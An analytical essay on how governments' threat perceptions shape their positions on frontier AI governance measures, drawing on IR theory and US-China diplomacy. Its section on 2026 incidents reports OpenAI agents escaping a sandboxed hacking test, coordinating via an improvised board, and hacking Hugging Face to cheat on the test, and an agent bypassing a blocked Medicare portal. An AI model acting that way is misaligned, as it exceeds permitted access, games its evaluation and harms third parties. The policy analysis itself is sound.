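# How national threat perceptions shape coalitions on frontier AI governance

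## What are states negotiating about, and where?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Governments have discussed international rules for frontier AI since 2023, with proposals ranging from an emergency contact line between two capitals to an international agency with authority over what anyone may develop. They disagree about these proposals partly because they fear different things. Some fear that a system will escape its operators' control or that terrorists will misuse it. Others worry more about a rival's lead or about relying on foreign suppliers. If such fears drive policy, an analyst who knows what a government fears should be able to predict which proposals it will back and which coalition it will join. A coalition here means a group of states that act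 together on a measure, whether or not they share the same reasons.

Worries about foreign suppliers reflect how concentrated AI computing is. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub.

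### The incidents of 2026

Security officials were already discussing AI before the summer of 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece posted on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) website on 3 July, listed four dangers that recur in national policy documents: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that behave in ways their operators cannot predict or control. It ranked the fourth as the most debated and the hardest to define, and an example of that danger occurred about a week later.

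OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced its usual safeguards for the test and tried to keep the models off the internet. The models were running as agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer to complete a task. Some of the agents got stuck, found flaws in an internal software service, reached the internet through it and left messages for one another on an improvised board. They then looked elsewhere for the answers. On 10 July one agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next days agents ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible and called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident".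 Its longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used the phrase "warning shot".

Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face hack, according to a Reuters count cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

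The second incident happened before the first but became public after it. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was blocked from some information on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and bypassed the restriction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

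Neither incident did much damage, but both mattered to governments because, to the victim, an intrusion that no human ordered can look exactly like one ordered by a foreign government. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that major powers which already distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. Australia and the United States are allies, so the Medicare case carried little of that risk, but the same event between the United States and China would have carried much more.

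### Threat perception, strategy, position and salience

Four terms describe how a government gets from an event like the Medicare breach to a diplomatic stance, and Australia's reaction to that breach shows how the terms differ.

*Threat perception* is what a government believes could harm it, how likely and severe it thinks the harm is, and whom or what it blames. For example, after a breach involving OpenAI's agents, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and put much of the blame on OpenAI's delay in reporting it, though he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. So the harm seemed small to them, and their unease was about a foreign company losing track of its agents.

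A *preferred strategy* is the general course a government takes in response, such as racing, restricting a rival, pooling resources or seeking common limits. Australia has leaned towards common limits while courting AI investment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Albanese met technology leaders in California a few days before he backed international safeguards at the United Nations.

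A *position* is narrower. It is what a state says or does about one governance measure, including whether it supports the measure, attaches conditions, abstains or opposes it. On 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of frontier models, initiated by the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Signing the call fits the strategy but does not establish Australia's position on, for example, compulsory testing of models before release. An AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney told the newspaper that the country had no federal oversight of AI models.

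*Salience* is how much a state cares about an issue compared with the others on its agenda. Two governments can hold the same position on a measure but differ greatly in what they would give up to get it. Albanese included AI in his UN address, which suggests that its salience had risen. Yet analysts in the same report contrast his government's slowness on AI with its drive on social media, where it introduced a world-first ban on accounts for children under 16.

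### The measures on the table

A governance measure is a specific rule or arrangement that states could adopt. The table runs roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Measure | What a state would agree to do | What it would cost that state |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Tell other governments when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | Admitting failures, possibly to a rival |
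| Shared testing methods | Exchange or jointly develop ways to check models for dangerous abilities | Expert staff, and some disclosure of what its own tests miss |
| Common standards | Adopt the same definitions, documents and baseline rules as others | Some freedom to write its own rules |
| Mandatory testing before release | Forbid the release of a frontier model until it has passed through testing | Delay for its own developers, and a competent testing agency |
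| Export and access controls | Refuse certain buyers advanced chips, computing power or models | Lost sales and the risk of retaliation |
| Capability thresholds | Impose strict duties, or a halt, once a model reaches a set level | Constraints that fall on its best models first |
| Verified limits on development | Stay under an agreed cap and let others check | A possible lead over rivals, and secrecy in its data centres |
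| International oversight body | Give an organisation authority over some of the above | Money, and part of its final say |

The ranking is only approximate, because how much a state gives up by accepting a measure depends on the state. A country with no frontier developers loses little from a cap on development. Camelli and de Mooij point out that many states cannot test models. For those states, shared testing methods would be more a benefit than a concession.

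Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even an alert system would first require Washington and Beijing each to have domestic rules obliging AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He added that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The Medicare case shows why domestic reporting rules are needed first. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told Canberra on 10 September, at least ten days later; the GCSP piece favours a limit of about 72 hours. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose supplementing alerts with shared definitions of an incident, routine exchange of information, and a joint review afterwards,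 modelled on an existing US-China arrangement for consultations on military safety at sea.

In shared testing, two governments compare how they look for a dangerous ability, but each can still regulate as it pleases. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting such an exchange with China. Common standards go further and align the rules themselves. Camelli and de Mooij propose minimum requirements for documentation and disclosure, and templates for mutual recognition, under which one country would accept another's regulatory checks.

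The GCSP piece calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement among the major powers, but its own examples suggest that this overstates the agreement. Governments may well agree that these systems should be tested and remain far apart on whether to require it. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing and provides for a voluntary scheme, in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes legal obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

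Export and access controls differ from the other items on the list because a state can impose them alone and aims them at someone else. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's remark that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the chips they may still buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply. If he is right, one drawback of such controls is that customers learn to do without the seller.

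Regulators setting thresholds have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model, as a stand-in for its ability. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, alongside capability and social impact, and the GCSP piece finds a similar marker in a Chinese standards framework and a comparable aim in an American draft bill. It recommends an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with evidence of what a model can do. It also recommends regular review, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of compute. A threshold that only requires developers to file a report imposes little burden, but one that requires them to stop could decide who leads the field.

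Limits on development raise the problem of verification, or how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. To verify a cap on training runs, states would need information about each other's data centres, through declarations of chip holdings, inspections or technical monitoring. A state that honours the cap while a rival secretly breaks it ends up worse off than with no agreement, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. The US-China talks of 2026 are far from producing such an agreement, and the experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two governments even to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

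An international body could be anything from a secretariat to an inspectorate. Camelli and de Mooij outline a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory, all designed for coordination. A body that enforced a cap would need much stronger powers than these three.

### The forums and how they decide

At an AI summit, the participating governments negotiate a declaration and each decides whether to sign. There is no vote, and the declaration is not legally binding. A government that refuses to sign cannot stop the others from publishing the declaration, but the document loses much of its influence if that country leads in AI, as when the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

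The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. A simple majority decides most questions, but important ones, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds of those voting. Its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Members often seek consensus, which means that a resolution is adopted without formal objection, even though some states may strongly disagree with it. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* recounts how, the following month, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI before the Security Council. At the Dialogue, governments, companies and scientists exchange views for two days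 a year but do not draft a treaty, and the UN gave the process no new money from its regular budget.

Some smaller bodies work by consensus. The G20, a group of the largest economies, issues joint texts only when all members agree, so one government can block a sentence or a whole document. Members can still agree on general language. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the United States and China both signed a set of principles for emerging technologies around the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill in 2026. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

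Bilateral talks need the consent of only two governments, which do not have to want the same thing. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks and the decision to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government then published its own account. The two accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, but the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear at that point what would trigger an alert or what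 an alert would contain.

After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more broadly that AI should always remain under human control. Such arrangements can also lapse when governments change. An earlier US-China channel, opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

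Small clubs choose their own members and agree among themselves. The G7 group of rich democracies is the established example, and the countries behind the Stubb-Støre call may become another. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to lead, but concede that the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, can move faster on technical standards. They object that too many countries are left out, counting 118 outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. Leaving countries out matters little for some measures, such as common standards, which can benefit a club's members even if nobody else adopts them. But a limit on development would do little good unless every state able to train a frontier model accepted it.

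## How does a perceived threat become a position on a governance measure?

A government that fears some effect of AI first chooses a general strategy. When negotiators propose a particular measure, it then has to judge the measure's drawbacks, whether other states would comply, and what its own legislature and companies would accept. Governments that share a fear can choose different strategies or judge the same measure differently. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, finds broadly the same main objectives behind the AI policies of the United States, China, the EU and the middle powers (states with real diplomatic or technical weight that do not lead frontier AI development). These objectives include preventing harm, promoting innovation and protecting national security. If the objectives are so similar, governments' worries alone cannot explain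 why they back different measures.

### Beliefs that turn a fear into a strategy

A government's position depends partly on what it expects the technology to do. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion by what it expects from superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in every field. The dominance doctrine is that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain an overwhelming military and economic lead. The extinction doctrine is that AI will become just as powerful, just as quickly, but that humans will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much human work but leave the basic order of states and economies in place.

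A government that accepts the dominance doctrine has a reason to race, or to stop a rival from winning. One that accepts the extinction doctrine has a reason to seek a common limit, because it would lose even if its own laboratory came first. One that expects only replacement can treat AI as an industry to attract and regulate. The dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly over whether developers will learn to control superintelligence in time. So a government could switch from racing to seeking limits because its scientists changed their minds about this, even if its opinion of its rivals stayed the same. The paper classifies experts rather than governments, however. Many of those experts hedge across the doctrines, and governments probably hedge more.

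A government's position also depends on how easily it thinks rivals can copy a breakthrough and whether it thinks China is determined to win at the frontier. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman point out in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people disagree about both. A government that expects quick copying has less reason to invest in a lead. RAND, an American research organisation, has built a mathematical model of the resulting choice, in which a state weighs the perceived benefit of arriving first against the perceived risks when deciding whether to accelerate. Because both are perceptions, a state can misjudge either.

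### Threats from other states

Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory is about how states choose allies. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that they usually ally against the state that threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful one. The threat depends on a state's total power, its proximity, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Weak states without useful allies may instead join the threatening side, which scholars call bandwagoning.

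For AI, the theory predicts that a state more alarmed by China's intentions than by America's will help Washington restrict Chinese access to chips, even though American companies are ahead. It also predicts that a state worried about both will look for partners elsewhere. *The AI Balance of Power*, an article from the American think tank CFR, describes similar behavior by the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, which hope to lead in some part of the AI supply chain and so depend less on Washington and Beijing. Walt's theory is less useful for accidents, because a malfunctioning model has no intentions and a state cannot form an alliance against it. The theory should therefore explain coalitions on export controls better than coalitions on incident alerts.

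In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis explained how states that want only safety can end up in an arms race. One state's precautions make its neighbours less secure, the neighbours respond, and everyone is worse off. He thought this dilemma was most severe when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

AI meets the second of these conditions poorly, because a large training run looks much the same from outside whether it is for medical research or cyberattack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most human tasks. Its alternatives include an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications, the distinction Jervis's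 theory calls for.

*Information Hazards in AI Races* analyses races in which each competitor divides its resources between performance and safety. A competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and raise the risk of disaster. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the extreme case as a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more.

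It is much less clear whether attack has the advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people easily overstate the military benefit of getting AGI first. Armies adapt under pressure, and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers rare. Policymakers who accepted this would have less reason to race in secret or strike first. By Jervis's reasoning, they should also be more willing to accept incident alerts and shared testing, which reveal something about intentions with only modest sacrifice.

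Even a deal that benefits both sides can fail if one of them minds the other gaining more. Suppose that shared testing is worth 3 units to one state and 5 to its rival, and that the first state subtracts some fraction *r* of the rival's gain from its own:

value of the deal = own gain − *r* × rival's gain

The deal is worth 3 to the state when *r* is 0 and −2 when *r* is 1, and the state refuses it once *r* exceeds 0.6. Duncan Snidal, in "Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation" (1991), showed that concerns about relative gains obstruct cooperation most when only two states matter. They matter less when there are more states of similar size, because a state that refuses every unequal bargain falls behind all those that keep cooperating.

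Frontier AI, with two leading states, comes close to Snidal's hard case. A dozen middle powers should find it much easier to agree on common standards. Analysts can also assume the hard case in their models without defending it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between two primary actors, the United States and China. Such a model is likely to understate the room for agreement in a wider negotiation.

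### Consent at home and the language of security

In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), Robert Putnam described negotiators as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home whose approval they need. He called the agreements that could win this approval a country's win-set. An agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A small win-set helps a negotiator extract concessions, because she can truthfully say that her legislature would reject a less favorable deal, but it also makes the talks more likely to fail.

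The size of an American win-set depends on the measure. A treaty capping development would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present, while the president can open an incident channel himself. Companies matter too, even where they have no vote. CFR puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. A government in that position needs its companies' cooperation to deliver much of what it promises abroad. Putnam's theory also predicts that a country's position can change after an election even if nothing abroad has changed.

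Leaders can try to enlarge a win-set by describing a problem as a matter of survival. Scholars call this securitization. A political actor persuades an audience that something poses an existential threat and thereby justifies exceptional measures. The term applies whether or not the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and distinguished two kinds of security language. Threat-based language names an adversary, stresses urgency and supports extraordinary action. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm and supports precautions, monitoring and regulation.

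In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assigned about 20 percent of their codes to regulation and under 2 percent to militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, they assigned about 3 percent to regulation and nearly 11 percent to militarization, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The comparison cannot establish why the documents differ. The commission had a security mandate and wrote under Trump, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells leave open whether the mandate or the administration accounts for its language. Some of the counts also reflect subject matter, because a report about military AI will contain many military terms however worried its author is.

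The distinction still predicts that threat-based language will accompany export controls and military investment, while risk-based language will accompany testing and reporting rules. Rivalry tends to crowd out cooperation when governments see the threat as one to their nation, but the major powers have more room for a common response when they see it as a threat to humanity as a whole, which scholars call macrosecuritization.

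Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national fears do not always hinder international cooperation. A state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons may require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which also protects other countries. American rules requiring companies to guard their models against Chinese theft would also keep the models from terrorists. The researchers note that states gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated a convention against the weapons.

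Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk-based language supports more durable cooperation. They also judge that a reporting rule fits within ordinary politics, but that a scheme to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. So the alarm that could win domestic consent for a verified limit may also make the rival look more dangerous, and make it harder to win support for a deal with that rival.

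### Pushers, draggers, bystanders and intermediates

Political scientists studying environmental negotiations developed a simpler way to predict countries' positions. In "The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy" (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta classified countries by how much pollution harmed them and how much it would cost them to cut it. They applied the scheme to international agreements on sulphur emissions and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

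| | Low cost of action | High cost of action |
|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher: demands strict rules | Intermediate: pulled both ways |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander: has little at stake | Dragger: resists strict rules |

The scheme provides a useful first guess when applied to AI. It implies that countries without a frontier developer would be pushers for a cap on training if they feel exposed to accidents, and bystanders if they do not. A country with a large AI industry and little fear of accidents would be a dragger.

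A perceived threat has to be translated into a position one measure at a time, because what a country stands to lose varies by measure. A country that sells advanced chips may push for mandatory testing but be slow to adopt export controls. Even a country without frontier models may see a drawback in a cap if it hopes to build them, since the cap could lock in its dependence on foreign suppliers.

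The concept of vulnerability is harder to apply to AI. Scientists can measure how much acid falls on a country's forests, but nobody has a comparable figure for its exposure to a loss-of-control accident. Analysts therefore have to rely on what governments believe, or say they believe, which makes the classification of countries much less independent of the positions it is supposed to predict.

Rivalry complicates the idea of "vulnerability" in AI, which combines at least two fears, one of the technology and one of whoever controls it. These fears can lead a state to different positions. If a rival stops training larger models, the danger of accidents falls and so does the rival's future power, so a state may want that restraint whether or not it worries about accidents. Pollution control lacks this complication because a neighbour's cuts in sulphur emissions improve the air but leave the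 military balance roughly unchanged.

This problem is worst for the intermediate type, because the original scheme does little to predict what such a country will finally decide. Some of the "technological swing states" in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) may be of this type. These are middle powers that research on the US-China rivalry often overlooks. A country that both superpowers are courting may stay ambiguous as a deliberate strategy, which an analyst could easily mistake for indifference.

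### An illustration: scoring a verified limit

A small calculation can separate the two fears. The three states and all the numbers below are invented. The measure is a verified limit on AI development, loosely like the one that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose, which would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Each state scores the limit against having no agreement:

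score = accident risk avoided + (rival restraint × chance of compliance) − capability forgone − sovereignty lost

"Rival restraint" is what the state would gain if its rivals fully complied with the measure. "Sovereignty lost" covers inspections, exposed secrets and reduced freedom to decide. A state supports the measure if its score is positive and opposes it if the score is negative. Arvania leads in frontier AI development, Belmark is close behind, and Corland has no frontier developer. All three fear accidents equally.

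| | Arvania | Belmark | Corland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident risk avoided | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rival restraint | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Capability forgone | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Sovereignty lost, weak verification | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Score at 40% chance of compliance** | **−4.0** | **−0.8** | **+3.2** |
| Sovereignty lost, strong verification | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Score at 90% chance of compliance** | **−2.5** | **+2.2** | **+3.7** |

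With weak verification, Corland supports the limit and Arvania opposes it, although both rate accidents at 4. An analyst who knew only their fears would have predicted the same position for both. Belmark narrowly opposes the limit. Stronger verification raises the chance of compliance to 90 percent but takes one more unit of sovereignty from each state. Belmark then supports the limit, because it stood to gain most from restraining a rival and had doubted that the rival would comply.

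Verification alone would not win Arvania's support. Even at 100 percent compliance its score would be −2, because it values its lead more than anything the agreement offers. Arvania would also have to fear accidents more. Under strong verification, its figure for accident risk avoided would need to rise from 4 to above 6.5. Belmark's would need to rise only from 4 to just above 4.8, even under weak verification, so one bad incident might be enough to win its support.

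Belmark's support, however, depends on Arvania, because its 8 for rival restraint comes largely from restraining that state. If Arvania stays outside and Belmark puts the chance of restraining it at zero, Belmark's score under strong verification drops to −5. Counting the states with positive scores would therefore overstate the size of the coalition.

The formula makes two simplifications that could matter. It treats the reduction in accident risk as certain, even though a rival that cheats can also cause accidents. Multiplying the accident term by the chance of compliance too lowers the scores but leaves all the signs in the table unchanged. The formula also assumes that compliance depends mainly on detection. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that states must face serious consequences for breaking an agreement. Advanced AI weakens that deterrent, because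 a state that cheats successfully might become too powerful for the others to punish. Inspectors would have to catch a violation while the other states could still punish it.

The sovereignty term could also move in the other direction. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recommends mutual verification that confirms limits without exposing sensitive details. If engineers could make that work, compliance would rise with less loss of secrecy, and states in Belmark's position would be easier to persuade.

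### The Amadori model

In their scenario model, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens assume that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes, and work out what rational states would do without effective international coordination. Because AI access matters so much in the model, they think a fast-progress scenario is easier to forecast than most futures.

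The argument depends on automated research, in which AI does most of the work of improving AI. The state with the best system then also improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows. It can eventually turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could overpower everyone else. Superpowers foresee this and race to develop AI with heavy state support. The race ends with one side dominant, with humanity losing control of the AI, or with a major war after a state that is falling behind attacks the leader's programme.

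The laggard is more likely to attack if progress is predictable or the leader's programme is easy to observe, because it can then see that it is about to lose. This complicates the case for transparency, since knowledge of a rival's data centres reassures states within an agreement but could help a laggard decide when to attack if there is no agreement.

Fear of an AI accident and fear of a rival also combine differently for leaders and laggards. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US policy institute IAPS, explains why an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than one that gave the United States dominance. For the laggard, both fears are therefore reasons to stop the leader. For the leader they conflict, because slowing down reduces the risk of an accident but gives the rival time to catch up.

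*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers fare badly in every version of the race. They can hardly compete or force the superpowers to stop. One remaining option, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to side with a superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids war and then respects its ally's independence. The paper describes some partial exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a programme by withholding essential supplies, but according to the paper, superpowers would probably replace those supplies within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten retaliation, though the paper describes such red lines as too vague and too drastic to deter reliably.

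Because the model excludes coordination, it cannot be used to predict who will join an agreement, but it can suggest what states would face without one. On its assumptions, middle powers should strongly support a limit, and superpowers should support one only if they doubt that they can win or keep control. Amadori and Miotti work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to examine the model's premises closely, though it does not make the reasoning wrong.

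The argument depends most on the assumption that the lead will grow. If ideas leak or rivals can imitate them easily, the leader's advantage may shrink before it becomes decisive. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* treats the transition from a temporary lead to lasting economic dominance as something to be modelled. Perry World House's objections about adaptation and the difficulty of decisive victories apply to the step from better AI to military supremacy. Amadori and his co-authors concede that outcomes become harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research.

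The model also too readily assumes that states will do what they have reason to do. A government that expects AI to be an ordinary industrial technology will not launch an all-out race for superintelligence, even if, as the model implies, it should fear losing one. Middle powers may also have more options than the model allows. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that they preserve their economic and military leverage, be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them adequate access, and use that leverage to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help either superpower dominate them. The plan is speculative, but a state that believed in it would have less need for a patron or a global limit.

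### Do the fears come first?

All of these accounts assume that perceived danger shapes policy, but other explanations are possible. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name power, interests, ideas and non-state actors as possible explanations for AI governance rules, and fear of AI falls mainly under ideas. Commercial interests might determine positions, so that fear has little effect. Domestic politics might determine which of several fears affects policy. Or leaders might settle on a position for other reasons and then pick a threat that justifies it. If this reverse causation is common, fears and positions will match closely in the data even though the fears don't explain the positions.

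American chip policy shows how hard it is to tell these apart. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that gave trusted allies easier access to advanced chips, denied them to countries of concern and set quotas for most others. Within four months, under a new administration, the department said it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

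Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the US government had never defined the AI weaponization it wanted to prevent. Officials could therefore loosen the rules without evidence that the danger had fallen, and a debate about security turned into bargaining over industry. This favours the commercial explanation, since China had not obviously become less threatening. But the presidency had also changed hands, so domestic politics explains the timing at least as well. A purely commercial account explains the further restrictions of November 2026 less well, because they deprived American sellers of potential sales. The loss may have been small, though, if Chinese buyers were ordering as few of the permitted chips as the US Treasury secretary said.

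A preference for a measure may also come before the perceived threat used to justify it. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an article in The Cairo Review, claims that in 2021 and 2022 American discussion of computing power as a chokepoint shifted from preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general to a focus on China. The proposed instrument stayed much the same. The sequence alone does not show whether officials wanted a reason to use a tool they already liked or had become more worried about China.

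A government's public statements are weak evidence of what it fears because they serve several purposes at once. A defence agency and a regulator will describe the same government's concerns differently, as the comparison by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggests. An analyst who infers a government's fear from the speech explaining its vote also assumes that the fear led to the vote, which is what the analysis is meant to establish. Evidence of the fear has to come from an earlier source, preferably one written before anyone proposed the measure.

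Unexpected incidents are a better test because no government timed them to suit its policy. If fear drives positions, the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions should have increased support for alerts and testing much more than for chip controls, which do not stop a domestic company's agents from escaping. If governments were only looking for justifications, they should be demanding the same measures as before and citing the incidents as a new reason. The test can still be inconclusive. Australia joined the Stubb-Støre call eleven days after learning of the Medicare breach, which fits the threat explanation, but a government that already leaned towards common limits might have joined anyway.

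Testing the other explanations requires different comparisons. If commercial interest drives a country's position, that position should harden when the country acquires a successful AI developer, even if its security agencies assess the dangers as they did before. If domestic politics drives it, the position should change after an election or a shift in the governing coalition, even if the industry and the outside threat stay roughly constant. Cases in which a government accepts a real loss are especially useful. If a state backs mandatory testing over the objections of its largest AI company and wins no obvious votes by doing so, neither commercial interest nor electoral politics easily explains its position.

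The most direct evidence against reverse causation would be an internal record, such as an intelligence assessment or cabinet paper, that described the danger before ministers chose a measure and that they used in choosing it. Governments often keep such records secret for decades, so researchers are unlikely to see many on frontier AI soon.

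## What do the United States and China fear, and what will they accept?

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so few of the more demanding governance measures would work unless both governments took part. Each government sees the other as part of the danger. American officials mostly fear losing their lead to China, while Chinese officials fear both uncontrolled AI and exclusion from advanced technology. So far the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to the US Treasury secretary, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

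### American fears

President Trump's most consistent fear is that China will overtake the United States. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS in early November 2026, adding that this would put America at "an unbelievable disadvantage". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports the interview and recalls his September phone call to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. Trump told the audience that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax". He also suggested that critics of AI were helping those who wanted to stop it, possibly including China, and so saw safety warnings as part of the competition.

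Trump told CBS that China "has no guardrails", which is wrong as a description of Chinese law. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, notes that both countries have adopted domestic AI regulations. If Trump believes that China has no rules, he will see any American rule as a one-sided sacrifice.

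Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has described a more specific threat, misuse. In a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he warns of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead, which is also Trump's remedy.

American officials also object to foreign control over their companies. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. The Irish Times reports that Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council the same week that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios had told the Council much the same thing a year earlier, so the Hugging Face hack in between evidently did not change the administration's view of an international authority.

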